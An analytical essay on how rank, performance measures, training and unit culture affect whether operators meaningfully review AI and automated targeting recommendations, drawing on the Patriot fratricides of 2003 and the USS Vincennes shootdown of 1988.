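# How Command Pressure and Unit Culture Shape the Use of AI Targeting Systems

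## How a strike is decided and how rank can bear on the decision

Military targeting is the process of choosing what to attack, deciding how to attack it and checking the result. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) in much of that work. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that US forces used AI tools in the 2026 war on Iran to synthesize intelligence, help prioritize targets and build strike packages. A person still approves the strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions". CNN, reporting the testimony, noted that the law holds commanders responsible for lethal targeting but does not explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI.

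A person's approval means little if that person could not have withheld it. Whether they could depends on both the software and the unit, including what its commander measures and praises, how fast people have to work, and what happened to the last person who objected. Command pressure is the effect of orders, rank, performance measures or career consequences on how a subordinate judges a system's output. Command climate is what members of a unit believe their commander rewards, tolerates and punishes. Following a single target through the process shows where each affects the decision.

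### One target's passage

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the American targeting cycle into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, the mission, and assessment of the result. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision that allows for more use of AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's reading of internal documents.

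Suppose an analyst suspects that a warehouse holds rockets. The joint force commander, who leads the whole operation, has already issued guidance on which kinds of target matter most. The analyst's team proposes developing the warehouse as a target and opens an electronic folder for the intelligence, legal information and aimpoints. Once the folder meets a set standard, the warehouse goes on a list of candidate targets.

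Two checks follow, vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies check the folder's identification of the warehouse. This step is optional. The commander requests it when the risk of a mistake is high or the target may also have a civilian use, and the Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because that would strain the agencies. Vetting is meant to clarify risk and uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike", and the commander keeps full authority to attack regardless of the analysts' answer. In validation, a board checks whether striking the warehouse would comply with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law but does not make the decision.

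NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) has the commander chair the validation board, supported by operations, intelligence and legal staff, though the commander may delegate the chair to a staff branch. An officer with doubts may therefore have to voice them in a meeting run by the person who wants the targets. The doctrine also includes a presumption that a normally civilian object is not contributing to military action when this is unclear. The United States entered a reservation on the ground that customary law contains no such presumption. An unsure analyst can cite the presumption under the NATO text, but has to persuade others without it under the American position.

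Specialists next match a weapon to the warehouse and estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby. The Joint Chiefs forbid commanders to decide on a strike that may kill civilians "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm exceeds the limit set for the theater, the decision goes to the secretary of defense or the president. Otherwise the air, land or naval commander nominates the warehouse as a target for a given period. The staff merges all nominations into one ranked draft list, and the joint force commander approves, amends or rejects the list.

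Under NATO's definition, the approved target list "represents a formal order to component commands to engage targets", so anyone who questions the warehouse after approval is questioning an order. The Joint Chiefs also warn that removing one seemingly isolated target can make a whole list ineffective. The warning is militarily sound, but it also discourages late objections. After approval, planners issue tasking orders, and the crew prepares the mission, confirms that the target is still valid and fires. Assessment is the last step in the cycle.

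Unlike the deliberate targeting just described, dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. It follows shorter steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Validation and legal review still take place, during the fourth step. But when one aircraft can both detect and attack, the Joint Chiefs allow a "much abbreviated" approval process. NATO commanders may also delegate target engagement authority, the power to approve an attack, to lower ranks where their orders permit. In faster forms of targeting, fewer people review a proposed strike before the attack, and they may be more junior.

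### Where the software enters

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes targets or actions, leaving the formal decision to a person. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, point out that militaries have used such tools for decades and could use them at every step of targeting. Older tools follow fixed rules, such as a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, while newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, distinguish between two military uses, processing intelligence and nominating or recommending targets, which have different problems. In the warehouse case, software that processes intelligence might pick out trucks in satellite images, while software that nominates targets would put the warehouse on a list of proposals.

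The operator is the person who works the system and accepts, questions or rejects its output. Often there is a chain of operators. *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) examines an Israeli system whose recommendations reportedly go to intelligence analysts, who review them and send some to a commander for approval. In other headquarters, the reviewers may sit in a targeting cell, the team that prepares targets for the commander.

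Operators usually see a probability that somebody has already turned into a yes or a no. Andersin explains this for facial recognition, where the software returns only a likelihood that two images match and the user sets the threshold for accepting a match. Lowering the threshold reduces missed matches but produces more false ones. A headquarters that wants more targets can therefore get them by lowering the threshold before any operator reviews the results.

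Autonomous weapons, unlike decision support systems, select targets and apply force without human intervention once activated. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) limit decision support to cases where a human uses an AI system to make a decision. This excludes physical control, such as guiding a missile in its last seconds or steering a drone swarm. The boundary is not fully settled, and Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Rubber-stamping can also blur the boundary. If operators approve every proposal as a formality, the software is in effect choosing the targets. Nadibaidze and colleagues similarly distrust the word "support" because it presumes that the software strengthens the human role, when in many instances it appears to weaken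 it.

### Deference to a machine and deference to a superior

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Wood and colleagues list it among the common objections to decision-support systems, along with action bias, the tendency to act when waiting would be better. Unlike automation bias, which arises between a person and a machine, command pressure arises between a person and a superior.

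Two officers might each approve a strike on a warehouse in twenty seconds for different reasons. One sees a high confidence score and believes it. The other thinks the evidence is poor but knows that the colonel wants forty targets by noon. Their approvals would look the same in the system's log. Training in the software's error rates might help the first officer, but it would not help the second, who already doubts the evidence. For the second officer, either the colonel or the quota would have to change.

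Real cases mix command pressure with trust in the machine. A commander who tells staff that the system is reliable uses rank to create trust in it, and a subordinate may later be unable to say whether the commander or the system persuaded them. Fast approval therefore cannot establish command pressure without other evidence of what the operator believed or what the superior wanted.

### The "triage trap"

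Both officers could see the warehouse and the evidence about it. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), an essay for the defense website War on the Rocks, is about options the commander never sees. Talbert is a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command. The essay contrasts the triage trap with automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the triage trap, the system has already filtered out the alternatives and displays one "best" target, so the commander is left to approve a target rather than choose one. Rules about who may decide do not help, because they work only if the decider can see the options.

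Talbert argues that institutions, through their doctrine, command climate and evaluation criteria, determine whether people exercise judgment as a duty or treat it as friction to minimize, and that AI only makes this existing choice visible and fast. If an organization rewards throughput and apparent certainty, it will buy, configure and use software that narrows the options. Talbert's first remedy is therefore doctrinal. Commanders should specify when a system must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this slows the process. Talbert also proposes three smaller measures. The person who finds a target should not be the one who authorizes the attack, the screen should hide the confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment, and whoever approves the attack should state in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now.

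One reply is that human staffs have always filtered targets. The ranked list in the American cycle has a cut line, and a commander rarely sees what was dropped months earlier. Talbert concedes that the failure is old and says that AI accelerates it. I think the stronger point is that a commander can ask a staff officer what they discarded and why, but may have no usable record of this from a ranking model.

 

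Talbert's essay is an informed officer's argument and contains no measurements. Its examples are contested press reports about an Israeli system, a training exercise, and the 2003 shootdowns of friendly aircraft by US Patriot missile crews, who Talbert acknowledges could see signs that the aircraft were not threats. The claim that incentives outweigh software design is plausible, but it needs cases to support it.

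### Five routes of pressure

Rank affects the decision most plainly through direct orders. A commander can tell the cell to approve a target, lengthen the list or stop rechecking the system's output. This kind of influence is the easiest to document because orders leave records and witnesses. Orders can also protect judgment, as when a commander requires a second check on every building with possible civilian use.

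Output measures influence decisions even when no one gives an instruction. The first phase of the cycle requires measures of performance (roughly, whether the unit did its tasks) and of effectiveness (whether the tasks changed anything). A headquarters can count targets every evening, but it may need weeks to establish whether the loss of the warehouse reduced rocket fire. Where headquarters judges a cell by its daily count, each rejected target lowers the cell's score. Talbert observes that speed wins easily "when every metric rewards momentum and none rewards deliberation".

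A shortage of time or staff can produce the same approvals even when a unit's commander sincerely wants careful review. Software can raise the tempo, the pace at which a unit is expected to find, approve and strike targets, without adding reviewers. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026). Sometimes the shortage is unavoidable because an incoming missile leaves little time for review, and Talbert accepts that some safeguards must relax in missile defense. But in a planned campaign, someone at headquarters chose the pace and the staffing, even if the shortage looks unavoidable to an operator.

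How a mistake affects an operator's career depends on whether the unit notices it. If an operator rejects a valid target and the enemy escapes, the superior who writes the operator's evaluation may hear of it the same day. A wrongly approved target may go unnoticed unless someone investigates the strike. In a unit that investigates civilian deaths seriously, operators can instead be more afraid of wrongly approving a target, which makes them more cautious.

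Members of a unit get their status from peers as much as from superiors. Operator identity is what they think a good member does and what earns them standing. Where the unit admires quick operators, someone who reopens a folder risks looking timid or slow. Talbert names "The AI already checked that" as one of the most dangerous phrases in operations centers. Even when a colleague of equal rank says it, it makes a further check seem unnecessary. Peer pressure of this kind leaves few documents, so the evidence comes mostly from interviews and memoirs, which can be distorted by faulty memory and self-justification.

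### Testing whether an operator can refuse

Official standards are too loose to settle whether a particular operator had real freedom. The Cove, an Australian Army website, cites "appropriate human oversight" for Britain and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO, and neither phrase tells an observer what to look for. Four conditions are easier to check:

- The operator has enough time to examine the target. Andersin likewise concludes that commanders need sufficient time to verify what an algorithm proposes.
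- The operator can reach the underlying evidence, meaning the images, intercepts or reports behind the score. In the exercise that Talbert describes, an AI system monitoring hotel cameras lost a man who left by a side exit with his head lowered. An analyst rewound the footage and recognized his uneven walk. With only the system's ranked matches to go on, the analyst could not have done so. Ease of access counts as well: if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one, Talbert warns, approval becomes the default.
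- The operator has authority to refuse, so that a "no" stops the target or sends it to someone who must answer the objection. American vetting analysts lack this power, since their doubts leave the commander free to strike.
- Refusal carries no penalty. A written guarantee is weak evidence here. What happened to people who refused is much better, and a unit in which nobody has ever refused offers no evidence either way.

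An operator needs time, access to the evidence, formal authority to object, and protection from reprisal. Having ten minutes to review a folder helps little if the operator cannot open the images, and a captain who saw the last objector lose a post is unlikely to use the authority to object.

Only the time condition lends itself to arithmetic. Review time is the average time one person can give to one proposed target:

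review time in seconds = reviewers × 3,600 ÷ targets per hour

As a hypothetical example, if six reviewers receive 120 targets an hour, they have 6 × 3,600 ÷ 120 = 180 seconds for each target. If the software doubles the flow and the staff stays the same, they have 90 seconds. If a careful review takes ten minutes, six people can complete only 36 an hour, and the other 84 of the original 120 targets must wait, go unexamined or get a less thorough review.

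The result is the most time reviewers could spend on each proposal, because it assumes that they do nothing else and never rest. If two people must each check every target, each has half that time. The count of reviewers should include only those on shift, and the count of targets should include every proposal, including rejected ones. Published figures often give the number of strikes instead, which makes the time per proposal look longer than it was. An average also hides how review time varies between targets, since a cell may approve familiar military sites in seconds and spend an hour on a building beside a school.

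## US Patriot and Aegis air-defense crews, 1988 to 2003

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defense systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar, classify which ones are hostile and guide interceptor missiles toward them. Both have served since the 1980s and use fixed rules instead of learned patterns, but their crews faced a problem that targeting staff now face with AI, which is that a person has little time to disagree when a computer presents a target as hostile. In 1988, an Aegis crew shot down an Iranian airliner after misreporting data that the computer had right. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft after accepting the system's wrong classifications.

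### How Patriot classified a track

A track is the system's running record of one object in the sky. Patriot's computer labels the object, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, by comparing its speed, course and other characteristics with stored criteria. It also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio exchange in which the battery sends a coded query and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. A missing answer counts toward labeling the object hostile.

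A separate setting determines whether a crew runs Patriot in semi-automatic or automatic firing mode. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes both. In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the threats and an operator must order each launch, so Patriot is a form of decision support. In automatic mode, the computer launches by itself unless an operator stops it, which makes Patriot an autonomous weapon under supervision.

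In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a short-lived 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered, and Hawley calls its rules brittle, meaning that they handled unusual or ambiguous objects unreliably. The crew had to deal with those cases, but in automatic mode they had few ways to influence the computer's reasoning and could do little except let an engagement run or stop it.

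When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles that flew too fast for an operator to handle each step, so crews switched to automatic. Their apparent success persuaded the Army to rely on that mode. Kahn and colleagues cite Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the default.

The sky over Iraq in 2003 held very few missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition sorties (single flights by one aircraft) in 30 days. It gave the ratio as 4,000 friendly flights to each hostile missile. US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Nine were against missiles, and the other two were fratricides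 that killed three aircrew. (Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* gives three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, apparently by adding a case in which a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to the aircraft.)

Two wrong engagements in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000, but two in 11 decisions to fire is 18 percent. A crew could have watched the computer classify thousands of aircraft correctly and still have had poor grounds for trusting it when it displayed a missile. The automation worked well against actual missiles, with the Defense Science Board rating eight of the nine intercepts successes and the ninth a probable success. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points out that automatic defense would have made more sense under heavy missile attack, but the crews in 2003 were mostly looking at their own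 side's aircraft.

### The Tornado

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending toward Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. Patriot crews in the war were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no general air-defense role, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. The computer had labeled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so the crew believed it was heading for them.

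The RAF board of inquiry's report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), describes a long chain of causes. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The Patriot crew sent an IFF query and got no answer. The board concluded that the aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. Unencrypted IFF codes, which all coalition aircraft used, might still have identified the Tornado, but the battery had not loaded them. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighboring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture.

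The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. It judged that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had delayed, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. Hawley puts the time at less than ten seconds, though the two figures may measure different intervals. A minute would have given the crew time to wait and watch, but in ten seconds they could have done little more than query the track. In either case, they thought a missile was flying at their radar, so waiting looked dangerous.

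Neither inquiry describes an officer pressing the crew to fire. US Central Command, which ran the war, decided that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and its investigators found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew had the authority to hold fire, but they had no evidence beyond the symbol on the screen and no reason to doubt it. The RAF board noted that the Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognizing false alarms.

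### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired again. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the computers in automatic mode. The computer could still select a target, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On April 2, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk over central Iraq. One Patriot battery mistook an F/A-18 for a missile and reported it to the battalion's command center, which made the same mistake. A second battery, closer to the front, detected the aircraft and concluded that it was a missile heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), says operators at all three sites grew "increasingly confident"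 as the reports agreed.

That agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Ding explains that Patriot radars could generate false missile tracks when they worked close together and followed the same aircraft. Hawley attributes this track to electromagnetic interference. If interference produced both batteries' tracks, the two reports contained the same error.

The tactical director, the officer running the battalion's fight, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or forgot under stress, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. If Hawley is right, nobody in the chain of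 command decided to shoot, and the order to get ready caused a launch because of a safeguard that commanders had improvised ten days earlier.

In the official summary, however, the command center ordered the launch of two missiles, which sounds like a deliberate decision. Hawley's version explains more but dates from 14 years later. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that the investigators found violations of standard launch procedures, but the summary gives no further detail. The accounts of discipline also conflict. A Central Command spokeswoman announced that no action was warranted, whereas Hawley recalls that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Central Command may have rejected the recommendation. From a reprimand on that ground, other officers would at least have learned that they were expected to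 overrule the computer, though Hawley thought it unfair because the board was judging the director with hindsight.

### Hawley on training and command climate

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews had developed what he called "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team spent the summer and fall reading documents from the inquiries, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train.

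Tests before the 2003 war had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but its developers did not fully correct the fault, and warnings about it never reached crew training or written tactics. Crews had instead learned from the 1991 Gulf War to trust the system. Drawing on the Army's classified inquiries, Hawley describes a culture that emphasized "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

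The Army's own board of inquiry criticized Patriot training for emphasizing "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". Crews practiced air battles much as they practiced setting up their equipment, as a routine to master. Instructors concentrated on certifying crews for the duty rotation, and completing the drills became the working measure of readiness, though it did not show whether a crew would recognize a false track. A Patriot platoon leader quoted by CAPSS (2026), an Indian institute for air-power studies, complained that the practice battles had too much going on at once, "so all it trains you to do is just react".

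Crews were also inexperienced. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) cites an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert at a complex activity. Other researchers put the figure at 10,000 hours. The practice has to include coaching, because people do not improve just by repeating a task. The Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, both in the two-person van from which a battery fights and at battalion headquarters, and then moved them on before they became proficient. An operator without enough experience has trouble telling an odd track from an ordinary one, and so has little basis for overruling the computer. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully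 automated.

In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley writes that the crews did what they had learned in training and "what Patriot's culture and command climate emphasized and reinforced". He traces their mistakes back years, to designers, software engineers, testers, trainers and unit commanders.

The part about training is well supported. The RAF board described it in nearly the same words, and the Defense Science Board wrote that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". The three findings aren't independent, because British and American investigators exchanged evidence and Army officials briefed the Defense Science Board, but nobody involved seems to have disputed the point. Climate is harder to establish. Hawley infers it from documents, interviews and observation, and cites no measurement of what crews believed their commanders would reward. He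 also had a stake in the answer, because the Army had not acted on a paper he wrote in 1992 warning about its reliance on automation.

There are signs that soldiers did not fully trust the Patriot system by the time of the second shootdown. In *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery during the war, describes operators who wondered what was real because their screens showed missiles that were actually friendly aircraft or nothing at all. The commanders who put launchers on standby also had doubts. If soldiers broke launch procedures in the F/A-18 case, as Central Command found, "did what they had been trained to do" does not fully describe that crew.

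The Patriot evidence shows a recognizable kind of command pressure, which the Army exerted beforehand through doctrine and drills that taught crews to believe the computer. The evidence includes no case of an officer who doubted a target but approved it to satisfy a superior. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado appear to have had no doubts to suppress, so a guarantee that they could refuse without penalty would probably have changed nothing that night.

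### What the Army changed

After the second fratricide, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, made the first correction by withdrawing their authority to fire, even in self-defense. A battery often has too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of the fight. By luck, no more missiles came. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

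The Army then worked on the equipment. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios that connected battalions to higher headquarters and software that better identified and classified objects. Engineers also replaced the standby workaround with a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before each engagement. Another proposal was a battalion-level Fire Coordination Center, similar in concept to the combat information center on a Navy Aegis cruiser. It was an admission that two people in a van could no longer make engagement decisions alone.

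Training changed less. Instructors added scenarios like those of 2003 and taught trainees how to question the computer's labels. Hawley thinks the most important change may be the acceptance that the system can be wrong. But the Army did not substantially lengthen the training, and its personnel rules kept moving operators to new assignments. Hawley's team got good results from a demonstration course built around coached practice. Units gained access to the course's training equipment, but the Army did not reorganize its teaching around the method.

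The old errors soon returned when a unit tested new Patriot software after training in 2005 and 2006. Hawley called fratricides and the conditions that produce them "all-too-frequent" in that test, but the request to release the software to the field mostly did not address the crew's problems. In 2017 he reported that crews still made similar mistakes in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. By then the Army had told crews for years that the system was fallible. Crews need skill as well as permission to act on that knowledge in a real engagement, and the Army had invested much less in developing the skill.

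### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in Iranian territorial waters in the Strait of Hormuz, after going to investigate reports that Revolutionary Guard speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Iran Air flight 655, a scheduled airliner, climbed out over the strait, and the ship's radar operators mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain decided to fire about four minutes after the plane appeared on their screens. Two missiles hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

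According to Ding, the official investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that Aegis gave the crew accurate data showing the aircraft climbing. The crew reported that it was descending toward the ship, as an attacking fighter might. Kahn and colleagues also write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Ding's account of the investigation includes only the altitude data, and this narrower version is safer to rely on.

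Investigators for the Navy and Congress attributed the false report to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an event ignore or misread evidence against it. The crew had reason to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, a year earlier, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and the Vincennes was already in a gunfight.

Later researchers put more weight on the displays. Aegis did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. During combat, operators had to work this out by comparing altitude readings taken at different times, either in their heads or on a scratch pad. Some may also have mistaken the shrinking distance to the aircraft for a drop in altitude.

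Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway reconstructed another possible explanation for the crew's belief that the airliner was descending. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474. A nearby American ship, USS Sides, was tracking it as 4131, and the computer automatically adopted that number. The computer then assigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When someone on the Vincennes asked for an update on 4474, the system would have returned accurate data for the Navy aircraft, which was descending, instead of data for the airliner.

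If Dotterway is right, trust in a computer's answer contributed to the disaster after all, but it cannot have been the whole cause. The airliner's true altitude was still in the system under its new number, and according to Ding, the crew came to believe the plane was an F-14 without Aegis labeling it as one. One officer who directed the ship's weapons was reportedly uncomfortable with computers and covered his screen with sticky notes. An officer who does not use the display has to rely on what other people call out, and they were calling out a descent.

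In 1989, David Carlson, the commander of USS Sides, publicly criticized Captain Will Rogers III, who commanded the Vincennes, for aggressive conduct in the weeks before the shootdown. Sailors on other ships had nicknamed the Vincennes "Robo Cruiser". Rogers maintained that he had acted to protect his ship and had relied on the information his crew gave him. The Navy did not discipline him.

Rogers's aggressiveness could have mattered in two ways. By pursuing the boats, he may have forced the crew to identify an aircraft in minutes while under fire. This is plausible whatever his motives were. A more serious possibility is that operators knew their captain was ready to fight and slanted their reports to suit him. Carlson's criticism makes this conceivable, but he was watching from another ship and could not know why an operator called out a wrong altitude. Stress, expectation and a poor display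 are enough to explain the false reports. Command climate may also have contributed, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

### The Army and the Navy compared

Kahn and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) treat Aegis and Patriot as close to a natural experiment. The two systems have similar capabilities, including firing without human input, but the Navy and the Army ran them differently. The researchers conclude that an organization can build automation bias into its doctrine, training and certification, or work against it.

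| | Army and Patriot | Navy and Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Automatic engagement as the default in 2002 | Preference for human decisions, although Aegis can fire by itself |
| People | A two-person van at each battery, often with inexperienced operators | Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors identify each track |
| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Manuals warn that equipment may fail and make the watch team responsible |
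| Fatal error | Crews accepted a wrong label | Crew misreported correct data |

According to Hawley, the Army certified crews largely on how well they performed set routines and did not test their judgment in unfamiliar situations. Kahn and colleagues stress that the Navy assigns several qualified people to a task the computer could perform alone.

The contrast in staffing holds up well, and the Army itself borrowed the Navy's idea of a combat information center. The evidence for a contrast in attitudes is weaker. The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it may reflect lessons from that event rather than the culture that preceded it. The manual's skepticism also has limits. It warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and tells sailors to send aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. But if time is short and no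 correct reply comes, it says "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", much as the Patriot computer treated the Tornado's lack of a reply.

Navy training before 1988 may also have been more like the Army's than the comparison suggests. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco report that the Navy spent more than ten years on research after the shootdown and concluded that Aegis crews needed to go beyond routine drills, learn to adapt in ambiguous situations, and train as teams. The Army's board reached a similar conclusion about drills after 2003.

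The evidence from the Vincennes fits a crew misreading the altitude at least as well as it fits a crew seeing the correct altitude and rejecting it because they distrusted Aegis. Kahn and colleagues therefore go too far in presenting the case as one in which bias against automation caused harm. One disaster in each service also doesn't show which approach is safer. The Navy has since had a fratricide of its own. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 and nearly hit another, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The comparison does establish that two services can give people very different roles around similar machines. The Army chose to make automatic mode the default, although the technology did not require it.

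### Ding's case against the software

Scholars usually explain accidents like these with one of two theories. Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents holds that some systems will fail whatever their operators do. These systems are complex, which means their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, which means a small fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Organizations need central control to manage tight coupling, but they also need to let the people closest to the problem make decisions to manage complexity, and they cannot fully do both.

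The theory of high-reliability organizations is more optimistic about safety. Its proponents studied aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines and air traffic control, which handle dangerous technology with few accidents. They attribute this record to habits such as deferring to experienced people regardless of rank, learning from small failures and staying wary when all seems well. Hawley draws on both theories, calling the Patriot fratricides normal accidents and writing that Patriot units did not, and still do not, qualify as high-reliability organizations.

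Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objects that both theories concentrate on what happens after a military fields its software, when contractors and procurement officials have already made most of the decisions that affect safety. American military software typically followed a "waterfall" process in which officials fixed the requirements, contractors designed and built the system, and operators tried it near the end, when major changes were too expensive. Ding argues that this process produces confusing displays, hides some faults until combat and leaves others uncorrected even after users report them.

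Aegis is his strongest example. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at its main contractor, RCA, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such equipment. In the mid-1970s he pressed for a display that would show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, to the point of "literally screaming" at his boss, but RCA left it out. Jaffe recalls that he sent the Navy a written specification and got a single meeting of a few hours. Congress's General Accounting Office also found that Aegis had gone through unrealistic tests, in which crews could guess the direction and timing of mock attacks. The office's staff did their interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight could not have influenced what people told them. Fogarty's report, by contrast, mentions Captain Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

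The missing indicator would have shown the very fact that the crew got wrong. Operators would have had to do that arithmetic under any captain, and a better display might have corrected them even under an aggressive one. For the Vincennes, Ding's explanation is better supported by the evidence than the one based on command climate.

Ding's explanation works less well for Patriot. He can point to IFF failures that had shown up in training exercises for years, and to the contractor, Raytheon, which left operators to handle whatever the computer could not. Nobody checked before the war whether they could. But he also argues that more experienced operators could not have reduced the risk much, because they had too little time and information to override the computer. The RAF board's findings count against this. The board thought a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, and a crew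 can delay without new software if its doctrine and training allow it. The Army also knew from tests that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The development process may have caused that fault, but it doesn't explain why the Army decided to leave it out of operator training.

Ding's theory also does not easily explain why the two cases differ. Both systems were developed with the waterfall method, yet Patriot crews accepted false labels while Aegis crews missed true data. Ding describes procurement as a cause that precedes the others and helps produce them, not as the full explanation. On that reading, he and Hawley disagree less than they seem to. Hawley is one of Ding's main sources, and calls the way the Pentagon develops systems an even more daunting obstacle than the technical problems.

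Ding's contrasting case is the software that the Air Force used to schedule flights in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers had worked with users throughout, and when the surge in flights overloaded the program, they fixed it within 12 hours. This supports involving operators early, but it was a single mission, and nobody used the software to decide whether to shoot.

Testing the two explanations separately would require a service that changed its procurement or its training, but not both. After 2003 the Army improved Patriot's software and displays, but in Ding's view it did not reform how it acquired them. It also adjusted its training, though Hawley believes crews still did not get the time to become experts. Fratricides then recurred in testing, as both explanations would predict.

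## Status and pace among US drone crews and strike cells

The Army used drills to teach Patriot crews to trust a computer. Soldiers also learn from seeing whom their colleagues respect, and this can affect which equipment they want and which doubts they are willing to voice. American drone warfare in the 2010s offers some evidence of both effects. Most of that evidence concerns people trusting or overruling other people, so it provides a baseline for the later cases in which software proposes the targets.

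### The medal for drone crews

On February 13, 2013, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta announced the Distinguished Warfare Medal for troops who affected combat from far away, mainly drone operators and cyber specialists. He said existing medals "simply did not recognize that kind of contribution" (Garamone, 2013, *Hagel eliminates Distinguished Warfare Medal*). Officials reserved the new medal for "extraordinary achievement, not involving acts of valor", according to a memo quoted in *'Comprehensive Review' of Military Medals to Begin in June* (Watson, 2014).

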